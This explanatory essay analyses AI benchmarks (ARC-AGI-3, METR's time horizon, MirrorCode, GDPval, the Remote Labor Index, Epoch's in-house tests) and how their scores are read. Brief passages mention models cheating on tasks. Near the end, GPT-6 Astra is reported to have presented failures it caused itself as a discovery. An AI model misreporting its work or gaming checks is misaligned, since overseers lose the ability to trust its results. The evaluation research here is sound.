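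One way to keep the old puzzles useful is to restrict the training. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model from scratch on about a thousand puzzles, in an hour and a half on a single graphics card. It scored 44% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde considers ARC-AGI-1 unsaturated as a test of learning from little data, if language models and systems trained on synthetic puzzles are excluded. This result is closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence than any frontier model's score, because the amount of training is public.

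### Games without instructions

The foundation changed the format completely for ARC-AGI-3, which it launched in March 2026. The puzzles are now small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player has at most seven controls: five keys, an undo key and a click on a chosen cell. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) emphasises that the games come with no instructions, rules or stated goals. The player has to try something, see what changes, work out what counts as winning and plan how to get there. In later levels, the player has to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

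Only 25 of the 135 games are public. The other 110 are harder, and they use different mechanics so that practice on the public games helps less.

The foundation paid 486 members of the public to try candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each game, and it qualified only if at least two finished it. This rule is the basis for the foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games. A game that eight of its ten testers failed to finish could still qualify, so an ordinary player would score well below 100%. OpenAI later used the official logs of the public games to estimate the average tester's score at 48%.

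At launch Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%.

The models' scores of 0.1% to 0.5% depend on how many actions they used as well as which levels they finished, so they aren't the share of levels finished. A model that finishes a level earns (h/a)², where a is the number of actions it used and h is the number a typical successful tester needed on a first attempt. If it needs twice as many actions as the tester, it earns 25%, and if it needs ten times as many, it earns 1%. Using fewer actions than the tester earns a small, capped bonus. Later levels also count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15.

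The squared ratio penalizes blind trial and error, but it can produce odd rankings. A model that finishes all five levels with twice the human number of actions scores 25%, while one that matches the human number on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%. A model that finished only the introductory level of every game, with five times the human number of actions, would score about 0.3%. Models that occasionally stumbled through the easy levels would be expected to get scores like those at launch.

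The scoring counts actions but ignores time, money, training and any thinking between moves, a choice the foundation itself calls opinionated. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model had used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. But its best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the human testers cost roughly $13 to $21 per game in fees and bonuses.

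Raising the reasoning effort made the runs cheaper, which is unusual. On the standard setup, Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort for about $48,000 and 62.7% at maximum effort for about $26,000. It needed fewer moves at maximum effort, so the foundation called the model fewer times.

### The same model at 70% and 100%

In March 2026 the foundation excluded custom scaffolds, which it calls harnesses, from its official scores. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human, and it argued that a future AGI wouldn't need such help. Its own experiments supported the policy. It had hired researchers to build scaffolds around three public games, then tested the scaffolds on games the researchers hadn't seen. With a scaffold from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on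 another. Much of the scaffold's benefit was evidently specific to certain kinds of game.

That spring, the foundation examined 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%, and traced the failures to three systematic reasoning errors (The Decoder, *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*). In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) instead attributed the confusion of its newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the official scaffold, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. One grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the model could see at most about 42 past screens.

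GPT-5.6 Sol had been working out each game again on every turn. OpenAI then turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other summarises old material when the context window fills up. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* misleadingly compared OpenAI's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. OpenAI had used the easier public games, while the foundation bases official scores on private ones. On the official scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the private ones.

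Chollet replied that scaffolds built for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, are still not allowed. He accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged that this allows companies' models to be tested under different conditions, but he considers that acceptable if the companies report their settings and costs clearly. ARC Prize now distinguishes two setups. The standard one is the same for every company and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The other, the provider adapter, uses the company's own method of preserving reasoning and managing long conversations.

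| Model | Reported | Standard setup | Company's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games) |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

Faisal gives the scores for the last three models. The table doesn't support a claim as strong as Constantin's (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, that GPT-6 Astra succeeded because of the setup. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same help and scored 38.3% on easier games. The settings added 37 points to GPT-6 Astra's score, and the difference between the two models added at least 60.

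The choice of setup can still change which model appears to be ahead. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the standard setup, where no model is close to the ceiling. With the companies' own settings, the test is saturated, so only the standard scores can separate the leading models. But those scores now partly measure how well a model writes notes for itself, because it loses the rest of its reasoning. This skill matters less in products that keep the reasoning. For somebody deciding whether to use a model, the score with the company's own settings is probably the better guide.

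*ARC-AGI-3* had predicted that the best general ideas from outside scaffolds would be built into the companies' products, as step-by-step reasoning had been. Something like this happened within six months. The distinction between a model and its scaffold therefore depends partly on which company's servers run the software. By December the foundation was also rewarding such work. Alexis Fox, who had worked on the Duke scaffold, won first place with colleagues for a paper on letting a model use code to search its full game history.

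### A moving target?

The first version of ARC-AGI lasted about five years before a model passed 85%, while the third lasted a little over five months before GPT-6 Astra surpassed the human baseline.

On the more favourable reading, each version exposed something that models of the time couldn't do, and developers then found out how to do it. Reasoning models could infer a new rule from a few examples, which base models couldn't do. The models of early 2026 couldn't explore an unfamiliar game and work out its goal, but GPT-6 Astra could by September. Its notes show that it did this by writing down the mechanics of each game as logical rules, in a shorthand it had made up. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs explicit models of this kind, was impressed. His *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds, however, that nobody knows how robust the ability is,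 and that success on ARC-AGI doesn't prove a model is AGI.

The sceptical reading, which also has good evidence behind it, is that the foundation replaces the test whenever a model passes it, so no score could ever count as success. The foundation describes the gap between AI and people as "definitionally a moving target". When it launched the third version, it already planned yearly versions up to a fifth, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026). It also designs every version to be easy for people and hard for AI, so a very low first score results partly from the design, as it did for Humanity's Last Exam. A fall from 90% on one version to 1% on the next doesn't mean that models have become less capable or that the earlier gains were false.

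In his report on o3, Chollet argued that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. On this view, judging whether AGI has arrived depends on whether designers can still find such tasks after models have mastered the previous ones, rather than on any single score.

This answers the objection that nothing could count as success. The foundation also announced a target for each version beforehand, such as human-level efficiency on new games for ARC-AGI-3, and acknowledged when GPT-6 Astra reached that one. But the criterion for the whole series is hard to apply. If the foundation can't think of a suitable task, its designers may just have run out of ideas, and a task they do find may show a narrow weakness that matters little elsewhere.

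These tests may also not measure general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that Chollet's approach risks defining intelligence so narrowly that the benchmark measures only aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. ARC-AGI-3 partly answers this objection by adding exploration and goals, but its games are still silent, abstract worlds on a small grid. When GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that users were complaining of faults in the model.

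The favourable reading seems right about each version. If a model learns an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people, it has a real ability that models lacked a year earlier, whatever the foundation tests next. But the sceptics are right that a score doesn't show how far models are from AGI, because nobody knows how many more versions the foundation could make.

The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas. The human baseline will be especially important because most people rarely invent anything on demand. If ordinary testers can't do the tasks either, a low AI score won't be evidence of the kind of gap that Chollet's criterion is about.

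## METR's time horizon: measuring by the length of the task

ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of moves a model needs with the number a person needs. METR, the non-profit that had software maintainers review AI-written pull requests, uses the time people need as its scale. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR published the method in March 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of just under an hour.

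A percentage score depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks in a test. The same model might score 60% on one coding test and 20% on another, and neither number shows how big a job it could take on. A length of time is easier to interpret, and it puts GPT-2, from 2019, on the same chart as much later models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, calls this the most useful framework for making benchmark scores intuitive, though she works at METR. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that forecasters at the AI Futures Project called it the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI.

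### From timed people to a fitted curve

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the result. The shortest tasks take a person about a second, and the longest take more than 20 hours.

METR measures a task's length by paying skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to complete it as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If nobody has completed the task, a researcher usually estimates its length. The paid workers have never seen the project before, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* advises thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer, and less for somebody who already knows the code.

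Each model attempts every task several times, and METR checks the runs for cheating. Success usually becomes less likely as tasks get longer, so METR fits a falling S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the results:

p = σ(β(log2 h − log2 t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability of success, t is how long the task takes people, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fit uses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. METR's version uses natural logarithms, which changes the value of β but not the curve.

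Suppose a model has h = 60 minutes and β = 0.6. An eight-hour task is three doublings longer than an hour, so x, the quantity inside σ, is 0.6 × (−3) = −1.8, and the model succeeds about 14% of the time. Its 80% horizon is the task length at which σ(x) = 0.8, which requires x = ln 4, or about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings below an hour, so the 80% horizon is about 12 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon.

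A model's success rate on an individual task near its horizon can also be far from 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the task, though people often take it to be how long a model can work by itself. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Repeating a task does not make it longer, so a thousand one-hour maths problems still count as a one-hour task.

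### Why a scale in hours still has a ceiling

A time horizon has no maximum value, so it's easy to miss that the measure can still hit a ceiling. When METR compared ways of fitting the curve in March 2026, one slope shared by all models predicted unseen results better than a separate slope for each. With a shared slope, a model's best-fitting horizon is the one that makes the curve's average predicted pass rate equal the observed average, with tasks weighted the same way in both. The horizon is then a pass rate converted into hours. Hours are easier to interpret than a percentage, but they can't be used to distinguish models whose pass rates are the same.

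The table shows this conversion for an imaginary suite whose tasks are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from one minute to 30 hours. The slope is 0.6, as before.

| 50% horizon | Share of tasks passed |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 54% |
| 4 hours | 71% |
| 16 hours | 85% |
| 64 hours | 94% |
| 256 hours | 98% |

A model with a 4-hour horizon has a pass rate about 16 points higher than one with a 1-hour horizon, while going from 64 hours to 256 adds only 4 points. The same error in the pass rate therefore changes a long horizon much more than a short one. If luck adds 3 points, a 1-hour horizon becomes about an hour and a quarter, but a 64-hour horizon more than doubles. A model that passed every task would have no finite horizon, because a longer one would always fit its results slightly better.

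Saturation is easy to see on an ordinary benchmark because scores bunch below 100%. A time horizon keeps rising even when its tasks are saturated, so saturation shows up instead as a wide confidence interval.

### Version 1.1 and near-saturation

METR's first suite had 170 tasks, of which only 14 would take people eight hours or more. In January 2026 METR released version 1.1, which had 228 tasks, including 31 of that length. METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, generally because their instructions were confusing, their scoring was faulty or models could easily cheat. It also changed the definition or the human completion time of 53 others. People had completed only 5 of the 31 long tasks under timed conditions, so METR used estimates of the human completion time for the other 26.

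METR then measured 14 models again. The table shows five of them.

| Model | First suite | Version 1.1 | Confidence interval, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | 1.6–7.5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | 32–106 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | 74–201 min |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | 117–480 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | 170–729 min |

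The older models' horizons mostly fell and the newer ones' rose, so progress looked faster. For models released since 2023, the doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131, although the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. Measured from 2019, the doubling time stayed at 196 days, but that comparison reuses the old figures for the oldest models.

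The additional long tasks reduced the uncertainty in METR's estimates, but only briefly. The upper end of Opus 4.5's interval was 4.4 times its estimated horizon on the first suite and 2.3 times on version 1.1. But in February METR added Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and Cotra gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already describes the expanded suite as "now nearly saturated". When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it put a notice on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

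### What the March 2026 analysis found

As models neared the benchmark's ceiling, methodological choices that had hardly mattered before began to affect the results. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure that had penalised steep curves. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier models less. METR then looked for other choices that might matter as much.

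In one test, the analyst changed Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its record.

This happens because a logistic curve gives a strong model almost no chance of failing a very short task. When the model occasionally does fail one, the fit flattens the whole curve to make such failures more probable, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without the failures, the curve can drop more steeply. The same change nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours. A 50% horizon of 12 hours therefore depended partly on how often the model failed tasks that take a person a few minutes.

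Another test left out the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite. Most models' 50% horizons moved by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Four machine-learning tasks accounted for almost all of this drop of nearly five hours. Opus 4.5 had succeeded on them 0% to 50% of the time, and Opus 4.6 succeeded 86% to 100% of the time. The higher scores may well reflect real ability rather than contamination, since Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 also does unusually well on other optimisation problems of this kind.

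Task lengths are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of timed attempts fall within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of 4. The longest recorded lengths are probably too high on the whole, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

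METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of 2 in either direction. Most of the alternative analyses gave results inside the published intervals, but that is due as much to the width of the intervals as to the reliability of the method.

### A steadier trend than the horizons themselves

Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than they affect any single horizon. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles, but the time between doublings stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical spread between people, would change the horizons by a factor of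 2.3 in either direction.

That analysis also accounted for failed human attempts, which METR's averages leave out. People who failed would presumably have needed longer, and including them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas METR's correction for noisy task lengths lowers them. The trend could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because the long tasks would then look too short compared with the short ones. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

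A steady doubling time also doesn't have to mean steady progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human, without assuming a straight line. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and elsewhere it rises roughly as METR assumes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

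By METR's estimates, the time horizon rose from a few minutes for GPT-4 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If Fithian is right, much of that increase took little improvement in the models, and the later doublings represent more improvement than the earlier ones.

*How to game the METR plot* makes a broader criticism, that the steady trend follows almost automatically from the logistic fit, since METR mostly adds models it expects to advance the frontier and developers are trying to improve on just these kinds of tasks. This is partly right, because the horizon is close to a pass rate converted into a task length. But the fit doesn't determine how fast pass rates rise. The curve would have flattened if models had stopped improving in 2025, and the fit doesn't explain why the doubling time fell from seven months to about four.

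### MirrorCode: choosing a bigger program

Longer tasks take a long time to write, and timing people on them takes even longer. MirrorCode, which METR funded and developed with Epoch AI, makes tasks longer by using bigger programs. Rein (2026) announced the first results in *MirrorCode* in April, and Epoch AI presented the full benchmark in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) in June.

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, like ProgramBench, requires the model to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Its 25 target programs include command-line utilities, interpreters and cryptography tools. The new version must produce exactly the same output as the original, including on tests the model never sees, so it can't just store a table of expected answers. The designers sorted the programs into Small, Medium and Large groups, and they can make a task harder by requiring an uncommon programming language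 such as Ada.

Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI believes this would take an engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks. The model took 14 hours and cost $251. Its best version passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, missing an unusual case in a command for handling dates. That is strictly a failure, but Epoch AI reasonably treats the rebuild as nearly perfect.

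The estimate of 2 to 17 weeks is harder to work with than the near miss because the top of the range is 8.5 times the bottom, or about three doublings. If horizons double every four months, the two ends of the range would be about a year apart on METR's chart.

Even two weeks is far above METR's horizon for Opus 4.6, the previous model in the series. Rebuilding a program is unusually well suited to AI, since the program's behaviour is completely specified and the model can check its progress with tests. The model may also have seen the original code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some they seemed to have memorised. So memorisation probably doesn't explain most of the results, though it may have improved some.

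According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 led with 56% at the full release, and every model failed on the most complex programs. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes the developers' estimate that the leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

Epoch AI has since dropped the Small programs from its leaderboard, presumably because they no longer separated the leading models. The leaderboard now uses the 15 Medium and Large programs, generally in two languages each, for 30 tasks in total. Removing easy tasks keeps the benchmark useful, but percentages on the leaderboard can't be compared with those in the original paper. The budgets have also changed. One large task in the paper ran for 19 days and cost $2,600, while the leaderboard stops each attempt after 7 days.

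Bigger programs also make the test expensive. Each model attempts the 30 tasks three times, which makes 90 runs. The total would be about $23,000 if every run cost as much as the gotree one, and $234,000 if every run cost $2,600. The benchmark doesn't require a person to complete any of the programs, so there is only an estimate, of weeks to months, for how long the hardest ones take people.

### The November 2026 update

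On 20 November METR published results from a new suite with much longer tasks and some tasks that no program can score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that public models reach 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original doubling time of seven months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

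Some news reports misstated these results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time on the original chart as four months, but it was seven. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, repeats a report that models can finish tasks that take about a working week. A 27-hour time horizon is less than three and a half eight-hour days, and a model fails half the time on tasks of that length.

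The new figure also doesn't continue the old series. Doubling every 3.6 months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February would put September's models above 40 hours, but METR's highest figure in November was 27 hours. The new tasks may be harder for their length, or the 12 hours may have been too high, as several of METR's March tests suggested. Either way, joining the two suites' results into one line would be misleading.

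Cotra's forecasts show how confusing this can be. In January 2026 she predicted that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of roughly 15 and 40 hours. After Opus 4.6 she wrote that her software forecasts already felt much too conservative. But on the new suite, the best public result is close to her original prediction.

Faisal reports that METR estimated most of the human times in the new suite. That was probably unavoidable, since timing even a few people on tasks that last several days would take months of skilled work. But if these estimates are about as rough as those in version 1.1, many could be wrong by a factor of 2 or more. If the estimates for all the long tasks were off by a factor of 4 in the same direction, the horizons would move by two doublings, or about seven months of progress.

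### Tasks that need judgment

METR wants to know whether AI can automate AI research, a question it also investigated from inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Research includes choices that no program can grade, such as which direction to pursue, so the November update includes a few judgment tasks. In one, a model designs a new AI evaluation and METR's researchers rate the result. In another, a model scores philosophical arguments, and models did worse than people.

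Accounts of the evaluation-design task differ. Newsroom America writes that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Faisal writes that none was good enough for METR to use, a weaker claim because a proposal can contain a useful idea and still not be worth running. The summary above Faisal's article goes further, saying no model cleared the bar. But both articles quote METR's rating of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

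The ratings and the reports are consistent if the bar marks an acceptable proposal and METR wants a better one before it spends staff time on it. On that reading, models improved noticeably in a year but hadn't yet produced an evaluation that METR would adopt. At least one model cleared the bar, and saying only that "not one was useful" leaves out the improvement.

METR can't turn these ratings into a time horizon because it would need many judgment tasks of different lengths, with skilled people's results for each, and it has only a few. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects that trends on such tasks will remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tasks and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

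### How far the horizon carries over to other work

The most common objection to the time horizon is that it covers a narrow range of tasks, and METR mostly agrees. In a follow-up study, METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons differed in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. A horizon of "27 hours" is therefore meaningless unless the kind of task is specified, and an accountant can't use it to judge how much accounting work a model could do.

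Software work is also messier than METR's suite. In an earlier study, METR (2025) gave agents real issues from large open-source projects. Contributors to these projects discuss their work in public, so METR was confident that the agents weren't failing for lack of private context. The agents did much worse when METR judged their work as a whole than when it scored the work with automatic tests, which fits what the maintainers found when they reviewed SWE-bench solutions.

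The choice of tasks may also favour skills that developers can train. Most of the suite is private, so a model is unlikely to have memorised it, but developers can still train models on similar problems. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from repeated attempts and their scores, works best where a program can check the result, as it can for all of METR's main tasks. A trend measured on these tasks may therefore be weak evidence about tasks that a program can't check. The judgment tasks are METR's best evidence on this so far.

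The same week, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the tasks in METR's original suite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tries to measure the difference using internal data from OpenAI and Google. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for work inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, and finds that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher.

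For those larger estimates, Naam uses figures converted from a composite index of many benchmarks, not METR's own measurements. Version 1.1 put Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at a little over an hour, which is about 4 times the OpenAI figure and 7 times the Google one. The companies' data describe newer models, which would probably score higher than Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks, so the true gap is likely to be larger. But a factor of 33 or 41 depends heavily on the conversion.

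Some of the gap may also come from whose time is counted. An employee who knows the project might need 15 minutes for a change that would take a newcomer two hours. If the companies count the employee's time and METR counts the newcomer's, the same model will have a much shorter horizon at work without being any less capable.

Critics have also suggested that some of the assigned tasks may be impossible, which would greatly affect the 80% horizon. If 10% of them were impossible, a model would have to pass 89% of the rest to succeed on 80% overall, and the 80% horizon in the one-hour example would fall from 12 minutes to about 5. METR tries to remove broken tasks from its suite, but nobody does that for the requests people make at work.

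## Paid work: tests graded by people instead of answer keys

A program can score all of METR's main tasks but not most of the work people are paid to do. Someone who commissions an advertisement or a floor plan has no answer key and must judge whether the result is worth paying for. Human graders make that judgment in two benchmarks from autumn 2025, OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. At launch, the best models matched professionals on nearly half of GDPval tasks but only 2.5% of Remote Labor Index projects.

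### Occupations and freelance jobs

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector, they chose about five occupations with the highest total wages among those done mainly on a computer. Professionals in these 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, then wrote 1,320 tasks modelled on their own work. In one, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to turn two field investigators' reports into a single report on an insurance claim. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, and GDPval's scores are based on those.

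*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from finished jobs. The team, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, bought samples of past work from freelancers on Upwork, for $41 on average. They kept some of these and added others from elsewhere, ending with 240 projects. Each has a brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable. One project is a 3D model of a set of earbuds, with five animations of the earbuds' features.

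The team left out work that graders couldn't inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming, and jobs that require talking to the client. The remaining jobs lean heavily towards design, video, audio and architecture, while GDPval consists mostly of research and writing.

### What counts as success

In GDPval, an expert from the relevant occupation sees the request and ranks two or more unlabelled deliverables. The model wins if the expert prefers its work to the professional's, and the headline figure usually combines wins and ties.

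Work that loses a comparison can still be usable. Other experts looked again at the tasks GPT-5 had lost. They rated about 29% of the losing deliverables as bad or catastrophic, and in 23% of cases they thought the model's version was better than the professional's. Most of the rest were usable but weaker. GPT-5's win rate was 39%, so it lost at most 61% of the tasks, and at most about 18% of all its deliverables were unfit for use.

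For the Remote Labor Index, three evaluators compare the model's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the model's version as the commissioned work. The share of projects that pass is called the automation rate. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but a design could meet every item and still look amateurish.

Both rules require the model to do at least as well as a professional, so the rules alone can't explain why the scores were so far apart.

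### Why the first scores differed so much

Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score in GDPval's first results, with 47.6% wins and ties. The agent Manus led the Remote Labor Index with 2.5%, or about six projects, worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. GPT-5 scored 39% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index.

Human working time doesn't seem to fully explain the difference in scores. The freelance projects took people 29 hours on average and the GDPval tasks took 7, but *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) also covers APEX-Agents, a set of banking, consulting and law tasks that take people about two hours. The best score on APEX-Agents was well below the best score on GDPval.

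| | APEX-Agents | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human time | 2 hours | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Typical output | Short written answer | Document or spreadsheet | Images, video, audio, 3D models |
| Grader | AI model with a rubric | Experts in the occupation | Trained human evaluators |
| Best score, February 2026 | 30% | 74% | 4% |

The developers of APEX-Agents tuned its tasks to be hard for models, which may account for some of this. But the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* also reports that success on the Remote Labor Index doesn't fall as human time rises. METR's time horizon method relies on such a decline, so it doesn't work on these projects. Models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, yet they take minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours.

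The kind of output matters more. Mazeika and colleagues examined about 400 evaluations and found poor quality in 45.6% of the deliverables and missing parts in 35.7%. One model delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes. The few successes were mostly sound editing, logos, written reports and interactive charts, which either suit language models or let them use an image or audio generator.

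At first, the models also had only an hour per project and little of the relevant software, which limited their performance. The team extended the time limit and installed more programs before testing Claude Opus 4.5, but the model still scored only about 4%.

GDPval's tasks are easier than the same work would be in an office, because the prompts explain where to find the data and how to approach the problem. When OpenAI removed such guidance, cutting the prompts to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse. The original scores therefore measure how well models do the work after a person has already done much of the thinking.

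### The later scores

By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% on GDPval, with 60% wins and 14% ties. Patwardhan and colleagues argue that the test has no upper limit, because they could replace the professionals' work with a strong model's as the baseline. The test would then still rank models, but it would no longer show how they compare with people, which is what it was built to do.

The Remote Labor Index moved later. Import AI dates the big jump to July 2026, when the best automation rate reached about 16%.

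| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives these rates without confidence intervals. If the projects are a random sample of such work, Fable 5's true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 20%. Its lead over Opus 4.8 is probably real, but the gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 is about five projects, which chance could easily produce.

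The setup changed along with the models. The budget per project rose from $30 to $50, or to $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. Each project could take up to 24 hours, and a second agent criticised every draft until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects changes in both the models and the scaffolds.

### Epoch AI's own jobs

In October 2026, Epoch AI tried the same approach on its own staff's work. It gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria on average, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). Epoch would hand a task over to AI at 100%, but at 65% it would reject every piece of work or send it back for revision.

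The November round included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

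The "no task" result partly reflects which tasks Epoch kept. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will always look too hard for models.

The faults are more informative than the averages. Models reused existing ideas in research tasks, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the key findings. In October GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch's house style, drew a cluttered graph where an Epoch designer had made a simple one.

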